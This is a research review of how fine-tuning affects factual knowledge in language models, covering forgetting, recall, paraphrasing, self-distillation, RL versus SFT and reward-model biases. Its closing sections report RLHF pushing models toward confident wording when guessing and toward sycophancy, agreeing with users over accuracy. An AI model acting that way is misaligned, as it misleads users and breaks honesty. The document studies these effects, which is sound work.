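If partly known facts make the best training data, fine-tuning on them first might help a model learn harder ones later. *Gradual Learning* (Li, Fu and colleagues, 2024) tested this by fine-tuning Qwen2-7B on MaybeKnown facts and then reclassifying the whole training set. A second stage used the facts that were now MaybeKnown, including some that had started as WeaklyKnown or Unknown, and replayed 20% of the HighlyKnown ones to limit forgetting.

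Test accuracy rose from 29.9% to 33.0% after the first stage and 33.8% after the second. For Llama 3 8B, it rose from 31.6% to 39.2% and then 39.6%. Further rounds with Qwen brought no improvement. The 24% increase in acquired knowledge claimed in the abstract refers to the training set, where one stage added 15,533 facts to the HighlyKnown class and two stages added 19,265.

Some of the apparent learning also came from chance in how facts were sorted into classes. After the first stage, 6,821 facts had moved up to MaybeKnown from the two lowest classes, but 5,285 made the same move when the researchers tested the untuned model twice. Another 3,618 rose all the way to HighlyKnown, which none did in the repeat test, so some of the improvement was real. Some of the forgetting was also real, since 3,192 of Qwen's 34,426 HighlyKnown facts fell to one of the two lowest classes, compared with none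 in the repeat test, even though the model had trained only on facts it partly knew.

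## Whether fine-tuning adds knowledge or improves access to it

When fine-tuning makes a model start or stop giving a correct answer, the fact may have been stored in its weights both before and after. *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) states a more general claim, called the superficial alignment hypothesis. It holds that a model learns its knowledge and capabilities "almost entirely during pretraining", and that alignment, meaning here the training that makes it an assistant, teaches it which formats to use with people.

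Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned the base model LLaMA on only 1,000 prompts and responses, varied in subject but uniform in style. Human judges rated its answers equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases, according to an expert-written answer in *OpenScholar* (2024), a paper on automated literature review. The result shows that a small dataset can teach a base model to write like an assistant, but preference ratings don't measure factual accuracy. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) also objects that studies of this kind never fully tested the hypothesis.

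*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) also points out that the hypothesis does not precisely define "knowledge" or "capabilities", and that its supporters rely on three unrelated kinds of evidence: tuning with few examples, tuning few parameters, and prompting without any tuning. For factual questions, it helps to separate the claim that fine-tuning adds few facts from the claim that it changes only the format of answers. The second claim is easier to test, and it fails when tested.

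### Obscure examples teach a model to ignore the subject

In *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction*, Ghosal, Hashimoto and Raghunathan (2024) compared training sets that differed only in how famous their subjects were. They took PopQA questions about occupations, sports and countries and kept those with the most common answer of each kind (actor, soccer or USA). They fine-tuned one copy of a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on the half with more famous subjects, such as the actor Vanessa Angel, and another on the half with less famous subjects, such as the actor Edwin Wallock. Every training answer was true. The test questions had other answers, so a model could not answer them correctly by repeating a training answer.

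The model trained on popular subjects answered 44.5% of the test questions correctly, compared with 37.4% for the other model. If fine-tuning taught only a format, the two training sets should have worked equally well. Both models also did much better than the untuned one, which scored 20.1%, even though their training data contained none of the test answers. Some of that gain probably came from learning to give short answers, but the facts must have come from pre-training.

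The two tuned models did about equally well on questions about the most popular fifth of the people in the test. As the test included more obscure people, the model trained on famous people outperformed the other by a widening margin.

To explain this, Ghosal and colleagues analysed a transformer with a single attention layer. Such a model can base its answer on the subject's name or on the wording of the question, since the word "occupation" by itself makes "actor" likely. A training step changes the attention to the name in proportion to

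$$s_{\mathrm{rel}}-p_{\mathrm{rel}},$$

where $s_{\mathrm{rel}}$ measures how far the information attached to the name would move the current prediction towards the right answer, and $p_{\mathrm{rel}}$ measures the same for the wording. The name of a famous actor is the better guide, so attention to names grows. For an obscure actor, the wording is the better guide, and attention shifts away from names. Other questions of the same kind share that wording, so the shift also affects people who were not in the training data.

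The facts stay in the layer's other weights, but the model uses them less. Ghosal and colleagues prove that an error occurs once attention to the name falls below a threshold, which is higher for facts that the model stores weakly. This would explain why obscure facts are affected most. In the tuned Llama models, attention to names was lower after training on obscure subjects. That is only a correlation, and Dang and colleagues' results suggest that attention is not the whole explanation.

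Fine-tuning can cause this kind of harm even when it introduces no new facts. In a simulation where the model had seen every fact in pre-training and could recall them all in their original form, tuning on popular facts still gave about 10% better results than tuning on less popular ones. Longer pre-training narrowed the gap.

Results were similar on ordinary question sets. Models trained on the better-known half of the data outscored those trained on the other half by 7% on history questions from MMLU, 6% on PopQA and 4% on EntityQuestions. On the history questions, Llama scored 61.4% after training on the better-known half, 55.6% after training on the other half, and 58.8% after training on everything. For PopQA and EntityQuestions, training on a random half of the data worked nearly as well as training on the better-known half, which suggests that some well-known examples can offset the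 obscure ones.

These results are compatible with the earlier finding that partly known facts make the best training data, because the more popular half of a dataset contains both partly and thoroughly known facts. However, Wang and colleagues found that training on known facts made a model more overconfident, so a model trained on data chosen for accuracy may still need its calibration corrected.

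### Facts that a model stores but does not produce

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, looked for unused facts in instruction-tuned versions of Llama, Mistral and Gemma with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They define knowledge as the ability to rank right answers above plausible wrong ones. For a question $q$ with a set $A$ of right answers and a set $W$ of wrong ones, the score is

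$$K_q=\frac{1}{|A||W|}\sum_{a\in A}\sum_{w\in W}\mathbf 1[S(q,a)>S(q,w)],$$

where $S$ is a method of scoring answers and the bracket counts 1 when the right answer scores higher. External methods use the model's output probabilities, including the probability it gives to "True" when asked whether an answer is correct. The internal method is a probe, a simple classifier that judges answers from the network's internal activations. The researchers trained it on separate questions. A model has hidden knowledge if the probe ranks answers better than every external method.

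One question was which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus that shares the name B58 with a BMW engine. Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 76%. The candidates included two right answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and four wrong ones, which makes eight pairs of a right and a wrong answer. Answer probability ranked the right answer higher in three of the pairs, and the probe did so in all eight.

The full test used roughly 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. The researchers sampled 1,000 answers to each question and added the correct one if it was missing. On average, the probe scored 40% higher than the best external method, but the gap was 57% for Gemma and only 14% for Llama. For 7.2% of questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though none of the model's 1,000 sampled answers was right.

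The model's failure to produce the right answer also limited the probe's practical benefit. Choosing the sampled answer that the probe scored highest raised accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%, whereas adding the correct answer to the candidates would have raised it to 32.0%. Recognising a supplied answer is easier than recalling it, so the 32.0% figure is a generous measure of knowledge. The researchers also tested no base models, so the results don't show whether post-training hid the facts.

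Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, 2026) estimated how often errors come from failed recall rather than missing facts. They couldn't inspect commercial models internally, so they relied on the models' responses. For each of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, they gave a model the article's text up to the fact and asked it to continue the sentence or answer a question. They counted the fact as encoded, or stored, if more than half of the graded responses to either task were right.

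A fact counted as known only if it passed the same threshold on four questions asked without the article, two in each direction. For example, a model should be able to name both the venue where Oasis played their first gig and the band that played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro had encoded 95–98% of the facts, but failed to recall 26–34% of them without reasoning and 11–12% with it. Failed recall accounted for more than 70% of GPT-5.2's errors, and for a larger share in stronger models. Small models were missing many more facts. Gemma 3 failed to encode 85% of the facts at 1 billion parameters, compared with 23% at 27 billion.

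Rare facts were especially hard to recall. Gemini-3-Pro had encoded 94.5% of facts from the least-visited fifth of pages and 99.5% from the most-visited fifth. Without reasoning, it recalled 63.3% of the encoded facts from the least-visited pages and 84.6% of those from the most-visited pages.

The definitions make the gap between storage and recall look wider. A fact counts as encoded if the model succeeds on either of two tasks, but as unknown if it fails any of four questions. A model that passed each question 90% of the time, independently, would be counted as knowing only 66% of the facts. The 70% figure therefore describes facts that fail at least one question, not the share of wrong answers a user would see. Multiple-choice tests give better evidence for failed recall, because reverse questions were no harder than direct ones in that format and the models could often recognise an answer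 they couldn't produce.

Calderon and colleagues mention new facts introduced in post-training as one possible reason for failed recall, but they do not test it.

### How reasoning helps recall

Calderon and colleagues found that reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts that their reasoning models had encoded but couldn't recall directly, compared with 5–20% of the facts the models had not encoded. Questions about these facts need no chain of inference, so *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) investigated why reasoning helps.

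One experiment replaced the reasoning of Gemini-2.5-Flash with the words "Let me think", repeated to the same length. Compared with no reasoning, this raised accuracy from 20.6% to 26.2% on a corrected version of SimpleQA and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions. Writing the phrase once helped less, which suggests the model benefits from extra computation even when the text is meaningless. But on SimpleQA, filler longer than about 2,000 tokens made recall worse.

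The content of the reasoning mattered too. The researchers took the related facts the model had recalled, removed any that gave away the answer, and gave the model the rest with reasoning switched off. This recovered most of the benefit of reasoning when the model was allowed many attempts, and it worked better than filler of similar length. For example, when asked for the tenth king of Nepal, the model named Jitari Malla, but when it was also given a list of the previous nine kings, it correctly named Birendra.

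But the recalled facts may be false. On SimpleQA, 41.4% of answers were right when all the checked facts in the reasoning were true, and 26.4% when at least one was false. Harder questions tend to produce both more false facts and more wrong answers, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. They plotted accuracy with false facts against accuracy without them and found a slope of 0.84, where 1 would mean no effect. Random error in the accuracy estimates can also lower the slope, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

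*Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (Ma and Hewitt, 2026) reports that, by default, reasoning models do not recall facts through reasoning as well as they could, and that post-training with RLVR can improve this.

### Adding facts by restating them

Developers can also add facts after pre-training, although stating each fact once often achieves little. In *Fine-Tuning or Retrieval?*, Ovadia, Brief and colleagues (2023) continued next-token training of language models on Wikipedia text about US events from August to November 2023, which were too recent for the models to have seen. They tested the models on 910 multiple-choice questions, on which random guessing would score 25%. They compared this training with retrieval, which searches the same text for relevant passages and adds them to the prompt.

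| Model | Untuned | Trained on the original text | Trained with ten paraphrases | Untuned, with retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 48.1% | 50.4% | 58.8% | 87.5% |
| Llama 2 7B | 35.3% | 21.9% | 39.2% | 58.5% |
| Orca 2 7B | 45.6% | 51.1% | 56.6% | 87.6% |

Accuracy rose in all three models with the number of paraphrases used in fine-tuning. For Mistral, ten paraphrases of each passage added about 11 points, whereas retrieval added 39 without any training. The test favoured retrieval because GPT-4 had written the questions from the passages that the system searched. It may also have overstated the benefit of fine-tuning, since the models only had to recognise the right answer in a list. With retrieval, the fine-tuned models did worse than the untuned ones.

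Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, examined why restating helps. They trained small models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each biography gave six facts, such as a birth date and an employer. They then fine-tuned the models on questions about half of the people and tested them on the other half. With one biography per person, a model could reproduce the text but answered only 9.7% of the test questions correctly. With five versions of each biography that varied the wording and sentence order, a model answered 96.6% correctly. A larger model trained on one biography per person still could not answer most of the questions after seeing each biography 1,350 times.

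Probes of the model's activations suggest a reason. After training on a single biography of each person, a classifier could predict the person's employer from the activations only about 2% of the time until the text was about to name the company. The model had learned the employer as the next item in a particular biography and had not linked it to the name alone. With five varied versions of each biography, classifiers could predict all six facts almost perfectly as soon as the name appeared, and the model could answer a question that gave only the name.

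In the biography experiments, the restatements came during pre-training, and Allen-Zhu and Li warn that adding them during fine-tuning is often too late. That may be why Ovadia and colleagues gained so much less from ten paraphrases. But they also trained their models for at most five passes over the data, compared with hundreds in the biography experiments.

A developer may not have to rewrite all of the training text. In Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, restating some people's biographies also improved answers about people whose biographies appeared in only one version. Mixing questions about half of the people into pre-training gave 86.6% accuracy on questions about the other half without any restatements, though questions made up 80% of the training examples. Calderon and colleagues point to a related 2025 method in which the model writes question-and-answer pairs that are added to its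 training data.

### A more precise claim

For factual questions, the superficial alignment hypothesis needs two changes. First, fine-tuning on a modest set of questions and answers mainly affects how reliably a model produces facts from pre-training, and the choice of examples can improve or reduce that reliability. Second, later training can also add facts, but a model that has seen a fact in only one form may be able to reproduce the text but not answer questions about it. To make the fact more usable, developers need to state it in several ways, preferably during pre-training. SFT and pre-training use the same next-token loss, so whether a model gains a usable fact depends heavily on the amount and variety of the training text.

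## Why learning new facts damages old ones

A neural network stores many facts in the same weights, so a change that adds one fact can alter the answers to others. Factual plasticity is a model's ability to learn new facts during fine-tuning, and factual stability is its ability to keep old ones. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues measured both by adapting Gekhman and colleagues' 2024 experiment. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B on 8,000 facts that the base model knew well and 8,000 that it never produced, then tested the fine-tuned model on other facts that the base model knew well.

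Accuracy on the held-out facts again fell late in training, as the model learned the new facts. It peaked at 93% after one or two passes over the data, then levelled off at 78%. When the training data contained only known facts, accuracy ended at 96%. Two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters followed the same pattern, ending 11 or 12 points lower with new facts than without them.

Accuracy fell more on facts that the model knew less firmly. It dropped from 64% to 43% on those the model had originally produced with only some prompts. On the weakest facts, which had never been the model's first choice, accuracy was higher after training on the mixed data (about 14%) than after training on well-known facts alone (4–5%). Removing new facts from the training data therefore protects firm knowledge but may make weak knowledge harder to retrieve.

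### A test with invented towns

Kaplan and colleagues compared three explanations for why learning new facts damages old ones. If the model loses facts because it imitates confident answers, any new facts should do similar damage, regardless of their subjects' names. If it runs out of storage capacity, damage should be widespread and grow with the number of new facts. If new facts interfere with similar old ones, the damage should depend on how closely the subjects of the new facts resemble those of the old.

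The researchers distinguished between these predictions by inventing places and assigning each to a real country. Some names recombined pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others were random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The question wording and training method stayed the same, and the model learned all the invented facts in every run. After it learned a million name-like places, its accuracy on real places fell by 39 points. With random identifiers, accuracy fell by between 0 and 4 points, whether there were a thousand or a million.

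A shortage of capacity can't easily explain this difference, because the model also has to store a million identifiers. A general habit of guessing can't explain it either, since both training sets rewarded answers the model didn't know. The identifiers all began with "Loc_" and were easy to tell apart from names, so the model could have learned to guess only about unfamiliar towns. But that habit shouldn't have affected its test answers, because the test used real places whose countries the model had known.

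The answers mattered much less than the subjects. The researchers repeated the test with a million facts, replacing the real countries in the answers with invented country names or random labels. The loss stayed at 38–41 points when the subjects were name-like places and about 4 points when they were identifiers.

They also made names of intermediate similarity by replacing one or two pieces of each recombined name with random pieces. The table shows the results for 10,000 facts of each kind. Similarity is the average cosine between the base model's internal representations of the invented places and of real cities. A cosine of 1 means the representations point in the same direction, and 0 means their directions are unrelated.

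| Invented subjects | Similarity to real cities | Accuracy lost on real places |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Names with two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| Names with one piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Recombined real names | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

Similarity was measured before fine-tuning, so the forgetting can't have caused it. However, all these results come from one small model and one kind of question, which asks what country a place is in.

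The test also measures only lost knowledge. It is good evidence that interference causes a model to lose facts, but it doesn't show whether the same training makes the model answer more questions whose answers it never knew. Imitation could still cause those errors, and both kinds of damage can occur together, as they did in Pletenev and colleagues' models.

### How one fact changes the answer to another

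Kaplan and colleagues explain the effect of similarity with an associative memory, a simple model of storage in which every subject $x$ has a key $k_x$ and every answer $y$ has a direction $u_y$. The key is the network's internal representation of the subject. The memory is a matrix $W$ that adds up all the stored pairs, and the score of answer $y$ for subject $x$ is

$$s_y(x)=u_y^\top W k_x,\qquad W=\sum_{x'}u_{f(x')}k_{x'}^\top,$$

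where $f(x')$ is the stored answer for $x'$. If all keys were at right angles, looking up Milan would return only the answer stored for Milan. Real keys overlap, so facts about similar subjects also contribute to the score.

Suppose training now adds a new subject $n$ with answer $a$. The loss is $-\log p_a(n)$, and its slope with respect to the score of answer $y$ is $p_y(n)$, minus 1 if $y$ is the correct answer. Each score depends on $W$ through $u_yk_n^\top$. One training step with learning rate $\eta$ therefore changes the memory by

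$$\Delta W=\eta\,(u_a-\bar u)\,k_n^\top,\qquad \bar u=\sum_y p_y(n)\,u_y.$$

Looking up an old subject $o$ in the changed memory shows how far the score of each answer has moved:

$$u_y^\top\Delta W k_o=\eta\,\langle u_y,\,u_a-\bar u\rangle\,\langle k_n,k_o\rangle.$$

The first bracket measures how strongly the new fact pushes answer $y$ up or down. The second measures the overlap between the two keys, which determines how much of that push reaches the old subject.

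In a small example, Italy and Greece are the only possible answers, and their directions have length 1 and are at right angles. Milan scores 1.0 for Italy and 0.4 for Greece. The model gives each country a 50% chance for a new place. The learning rate is 1, far higher than in practice, so that one step is enough to show the effect. Learning that the new place is in Greece raises that place's score for Greece by 0.5 and lowers its score for Italy by 0.5. Milan's scores change by the same amounts multiplied by Milan's overlap with the new place.

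| New fact | Overlap with Milan | Milan's score for Italy | Milan's score for Greece | Answer for Milan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1.00 | 0.40 | Italy |
| Bergadena is in Greece | 0.8 | 0.60 | 0.80 | Greece |
| Loc_fcfb46ee is in Greece | 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.45 | Italy |

With many new facts, pushes towards different countries partly cancel. What remains grows with $S_o$, the sum of the squared overlaps between the new keys and the old one. A rough approximation gives

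$$\Pr(\text{forget } o)\approx g\!\left(\frac{m_o}{\eta\sqrt{S_o/d}}\right),$$

where $m_o$ is the right answer's original lead over its nearest rival, $d$ is the number of dimensions, and $g$ is a decreasing function. A fact with a small lead is easier to lose, which fits the larger losses among partly known facts.

The derivation treats keys as fixed, although the representations of real places moved during training, by an average cosine distance of about 0.11 for name-like places and 0.05 for identifiers. The supporting proof also assumes that every new fact has a different answer, but the experiment reused the same countries. Because of these simplifications, Kaplan and colleagues use the formula only to predict which conditions cause more forgetting, not how much forgetting they cause.

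Even that ordering can be wrong when the formula uses the published similarities. An average similarity of 0.45 makes $S_o$ at least 200,000 for a million identifiers, while $S_o$ can't exceed 10,000 for 10,000 recombined names. By the formula, the identifiers should do more damage, but they caused a drop of about 4 points, compared with 10.3 for the names. Much of the 0.45 may come from features that almost any text shares and that aren't used to look up a country. The formula explains the pattern for a fixed number of facts, but it needs a better measure of overlap to compare training sets of different sizes.

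It also gives each subject the same key regardless of the question. But Dang and colleagues found that learning new birth years mainly damaged the model's knowledge of other birth years, not of the same people's universities. Either the key also depends on the question, or the training data protected facts about other attributes by including examples the model already knew.

### Hallucination and knowledge arrive together

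Even before fine-tuning, a model can confuse new subjects with stored ones. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues trained a small eight-layer transformer from scratch on biographies of 64,000 invented people. It first learned how common each birthplace, employer and other attribute was. After a period with little improvement, it began to learn facts about individuals and, at the same time, to make confident errors about people absent from its training data. Its loss on those people was higher than that of a model using only the overall frequencies.

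The associative memory suggests why the model answers questions about unfamiliar people. An unfamiliar name overlaps with stored names, so looking it up returns some of the answers stored with them. The model was less confident about unfamiliar people than about those it had learned, so its probabilities still gave some indication of which answers were unreliable.

Fine-tuning the model on new people then destroyed much of its knowledge of the old ones within a few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new ones. Larger groups of new people did more damage. But in Kaplan's experiment, the model forgot old facts about as fast as it learned new ones. Zucchet and colleagues attribute the early collapse to the model's confident errors about new people, which took many steps to correct. Fine-tuning on people whom the model had seen only rarely in pre-training did not cause this collapse,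 and accuracy on those people rose from about 50% to nearly 70%.

The model's attention patterns hardly changed during the collapse. The researchers reproduced the main features of the collapse in a network with no attention, only a feed-forward layer of the kind transformers use to process each token separately. They conclude that the damage lies mainly in the feed-forward layers. But Dang and colleagues found weaker attention to names in a larger model, so attention may contribute there.

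The simple network also makes it harder to separate capacity from interference as causes of forgetting. Its 8,192 keys were random, so no subjects were deliberately made similar, yet it still forgot. With only 64 dimensions, that many keys can't all be at right angles, so some must overlap. A crowded memory can therefore produce interference between unrelated facts. A language model has many more dimensions, which may be why random identifiers did so little harm in Kaplan's test.

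### New answers in the wrong places

After learning a new fact, a language model sometimes wrongly gives that fact in place of its old answers to other questions. Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025) studied this in *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it* by separately teaching a model each of 1,320 short texts. After learning a text that associated joy with the colour vermilion, the model also described polluted water, sand and human skin as "vermilion". The effect was much weaker on unrelated topics, such as countries or jobs.

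The researchers measured this leakage by how many times more probable the new word became after other prompts. They could largely predict it from the probability that the model gave the word in the new text before training. Words with a probability below about 0.1% leaked into other answers, while more probable words leaked very little. This relationship appeared after just three exposures to a text. Because the measure is a ratio, a large increase can still leave a word improbable, but the models also wrote the words more often.

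*Learning and Unlearning of Fabricated Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) describes a model that, after learning a false claim that mammals came to Earth 79 million years ago, reused 79 for their running speed and the distance they travelled. Details from ordinary facts and from randomly jumbled ones spread into other answers significantly less. The overuse of "Alençon" in Pletenev and colleagues' models may have a similar cause.

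Sun and colleagues reduced leakage by rewriting the most surprising texts so that intermediate explanations led up to the unexpected word. The median reduction was 75% in PaLM 2 and about 50% in Gemma and Llama. In PaLM 2, discarding the largest 8% of the weight changes reduced leakage by 96%, and the model still learned the text. The researchers don't know why this works. They did not test whether either method preserves accuracy on ordinary factual questions.

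### Learning less, or staying close to earlier answers

The simplest way to protect old facts is to stop the model from learning new ones. Kaplan and colleagues did this by training only the attention weights and freezing the rest. The model still answered 95% of the known training questions correctly, but it learned only 1% of the new facts. The table compares this method with others on the original mixture of known and new facts.

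| Method | New facts learned | Held-out known facts answered |
|---|---|---|
| Standard SFT, all weights | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| Feed-forward weights only | 94.1% | 78.2% |
| Attention weights only | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| Weight decay | 90.9% | 80.4% |
| Penalty on distance from earlier weights | 94.9% | 80.9% |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 94.8% | 82.6% |
| LoRA | 94.8% | 83.4% |
| Self-distillation | 93.4% | 90.8% |

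Freezing seems to work because it limits learning, not because attention weights are special. When the researchers trained just one part of the feed-forward layers, the model learned 24% of the new facts and kept 88% of the held-out ones. Freezing suits developers who want to change a model's format or behaviour without adding facts. It is less clear how much to freeze in larger models. The paper's table shows that training all the attention weights worked well, but according to an appendix on the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models, only one attention matrix was safe to train.

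Self-distillation preserved old facts while allowing the model to learn new ones. The researchers first trained the model for one pass on known facts and froze a copy as the "teacher". They then trained the model on all the data with the loss

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\mathrm{task}}+\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(p_{\mathrm{teacher}}\,\|\,p_{\mathrm{student}}).$$

The first term is the usual next-token loss. The second penalises the student (the model being trained) for moving away from the teacher's probabilities on the same training text, so the method needs no old data. $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty and was 1 in the main experiments.

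The student can still learn an answer that the teacher considers unlikely. With $\lambda=1$, and ignoring a temperature setting in the full formula, the loss for a single answer token is lowest when the student's distribution is halfway between the training target and the teacher's distribution. If the teacher gives the new answer a 10% probability, the student learns to give it 55%. The new answer becomes the most likely, but the alternatives keep half of their earlier probability. This resembles label smoothing, so self-distillation might also reduce overconfidence, though Kaplan and colleagues measured only accuracy.

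Preserving the teacher's likely alternatives appears to matter. In the test with 10,000 invented towns, applying the penalty only to the teacher's 76 most likely tokens reduced the loss from about 10 points to 3, matching the full penalty, while applying it to 76 random tokens did not help. Using a copy made before any fine-tuning as the teacher slowed learning and protected old facts less well, probably because it pulled the student away from the new question format.

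Penalties on the weights failed because they limit the size of a change regardless of which facts it affects. In the associative memory, the size of $\Delta W$ doesn't depend on the old subject's key, so a change that also makes the model place Milan in Greece can be as small as one that affects no other facts. LoRA restricts weight changes to a small number of independent directions, but a single new fact needs only one, so this restriction alone doesn't prevent interference.

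Elastic weight consolidation gives extra protection to weights that were important for old tasks. Identifying those weights normally requires the old training data, but the researchers had to estimate importance from some of the known facts instead, which put the method at a disadvantage. Strengthening this protection preserved 86.9% of the held-out facts but reduced the share of new facts learned to 44.4%.

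Kaplan and colleagues tested the remedies on ordinary instruction data by fine-tuning the same small model on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a public dataset. A larger language model then compared the small model's responses to 200 instructions against reference answers.

| Version | Responses preferred to the reference | Known facts answered at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 38.8% | 82.0% |
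| Standard SFT | 50.5% | 79.5% |
| Self-distillation | 52.3% | 85.2% |
| Attention weights only | 47.2% | 86.0% |

With standard SFT, factual accuracy peaked at 86.9% after the third pass and dropped to 80.3% after the fourth, when preference ratings were best. A developer who chose the stopping point by ratings alone would have missed the loss. Both remedies avoided most of it, but the factual test had only 229 questions, so the final gap between standard SFT and self-distillation is about 13 answers. The researchers didn't train a version on Alpaca without new facts, so something else in the data may have caused the decline. They also didn't include questions the model had never been able to answer, so the results don't show whether the remedies also reduce guessing.

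A more familiar solution is replay, which mixes old material into the new training data. In Zucchet and colleagues' experiments, replaying biographies from pre-training reduced the final loss and helped restore damaged facts, but it didn't prevent the initial collapse. *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) replays the model's own outputs instead. On a benchmark that teaches a series of tasks, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's scores on earlier tasks fell by 13.9 without replay, by 2.3 with a 1% replay budget, and by 0.65 with a 10% budget. Ordinary replay was a strong baseline, but forgetting was 46% lower when the model's own outputs were replayed. These figures concern tasks and may not carry over to individual facts.

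### Why reinforcement learning forgets less

Training on a model's own outputs may also explain why reinforcement learning tends to preserve abilities better than SFT. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared dozens of SFT and GRPO runs that trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions and tool use. At similar levels of success on the new task, GRPO left scores on unrelated tests almost unchanged, while SFT lowered them substantially. The GRPO reward depended only on success, with no KL penalty.

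The KL divergence between the original and tuned models' outputs on the new task predicted forgetting best. It explained 96% of the variation in a small image-classification experiment and 71% in the language models. In the image experiment, measures of weight change explained only 34–58%, which is consistent with weight penalties failing in Kaplan's tests.

Reinforcement learning usually changes a model's outputs less than SFT does because it works with answers the model already gives. Suppose a model gives one correct answer 30% of the time, another 10% of the time, and wrong answers otherwise. Keeping only its correct answers produces a 75% and 25% split between the two. SFT on examples that always use the second answer produces a 0% and 100% split. Both models would be right every time, but the KL divergence from the original is 0.92 in the first case and 2.30 in the second. Shenfeld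 and colleagues prove that, for a simplified class of models, reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward ends at the correct solution closest to the original model.

Reinforcement learning might cause less forgetting than SFT because it trains on the model's own answers or because it penalizes wrong ones. Two experiments suggest the first explanation. Training only on the model's own correct answers, sampled afresh throughout training, gave results much like GRPO's, while adding another model's wrong answers to the SFT data as negative examples gave results much like ordinary SFT's. In the image experiment, SFT caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning when its labels were chosen to keep the KL divergence as low as possible, so supervised training isn't harmful in itself.

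*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) reached a similar conclusion with Llama and Qwen models of up to 8 billion parameters. Removing the explicit KL penalty from reinforcement learning made little difference in most of the tests. SFT still caused considerable forgetting when the starting model generated the correct answers only once, before training. Generating new answers at the start of each pass through the data reduced forgetting substantially and took less computation than sampling at every step.

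Output divergence may not be the whole cause. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) reports that divergence doesn't fully predict forgetting in a Qwen model trained on science questions. Reinforcement learning preserved more of the model's internal circuits than SFT did, but the model learned the new task more slowly.

For factual knowledge, the advantage has a more basic limit because reinforcement learning can reward only answers that the model produces. It can help the model recall a partly known fact more reliably, but it has almost no way to teach a missing one. These comparisons also measured accuracy, not calibration. In Tulu 3, reinforcement learning with automatic checks increased the number of factual errors the model made with near certainty, so a model can keep its knowledge and still become more overconfident.

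## Why reward models and human raters favour confident answers

The reward model in RLHF learns from raters' choices, so it can pass their biases on to the language model. A rater who can't check a fact has to judge an answer partly by how it reads, and the reward model may not have learned the fact either. If confident answers win more often than their accuracy justifies, training will push the language model towards confident wording even when it is guessing.

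### Raters penalise doubt but don't reward emphasis

In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Kaitlyn Zhou and colleagues looked for a bias towards confident answers in four preference datasets used to train an open reward model from the OpenAssistant project. They searched the answers for expressions of certainty, such as "I'm sure it's", and expressions of doubt, such as "I'm not sure, maybe".

Raters were mildly biased against hedged answers but didn't favour emphatic ones over plain ones. In direct comparisons, they chose hedged answers 9% less often than plain answers and 8% less often than emphatic ones. Expressions of doubt appeared in 5.02% of rejected answers and 4.47% of chosen ones. Expressions of certainty were also slightly more common in rejected answers, at 2.95% against 2.72%. The analysis didn't control for answer quality, so some hedged answers may have lost because they were worse.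 One of the four datasets is synthetic, so its preferences may not come from people.

The reward model had a much stronger bias. The researchers gave it questions about capital cities and responses that used 30 common openings. Plain responses scored 4.03 on average, emphatic ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. Under the usual formula for pairwise preferences, a plain response with the average score would be preferred to a hedged one more than 99% of the time. Capital cities may be an extreme case, since a hedge adds little to an answer that most references agree on.

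A plain answer already sounds confident to readers. Researchers showed 25 people the beginnings of answers to hard questions about capitals and asked whether they would rely on the answer or look it up. Participants chose to rely on the answer 89% of the time after an emphatic opening, 86% after a plain one and 10% after a hedged one. A model will therefore seem much more certain if it just stops hedging.

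Results from the GPT-3 family are consistent with this bias. When asked to indicate their confidence, the base and SFT versions used more expressions of doubt than of certainty, while the RLHF version used more expressions of certainty. Across nine deployed models, answers that expressed certainty were wrong 47% of the time on four-way multiple-choice questions.

### Agreement with the user

Raters may also favour answers that agree with the user, whether or not the user is right. Researchers call it sycophancy when a model seeks approval this way. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) examined 15,000 pairs of responses from a dataset Anthropic had collected to train helpful assistants. GPT-4 compared the two responses in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and assertiveness, and a statistical model used those comparisons to predict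 which response the human chose. It was right 71.3% of the time, about as often as a 52-billion-parameter preference model trained on the same data.

No single feature changed the chance that a rater preferred a response by more than about 6 percentage points when the other features were held constant. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features. Raters also tended to prefer truthful responses, but agreement could outweigh accuracy when the two conflicted.

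Sharma and colleagues generated many responses to each prompt and kept the one that the preference model used to train Claude 2 scored highest. The model chose more truthful responses when the conversation included an explicit request for the truth, so it could apparently identify more truthful responses than the ones it normally scored highest. Optimising responses more strongly for its score increased some forms of sycophancy but reduced others.

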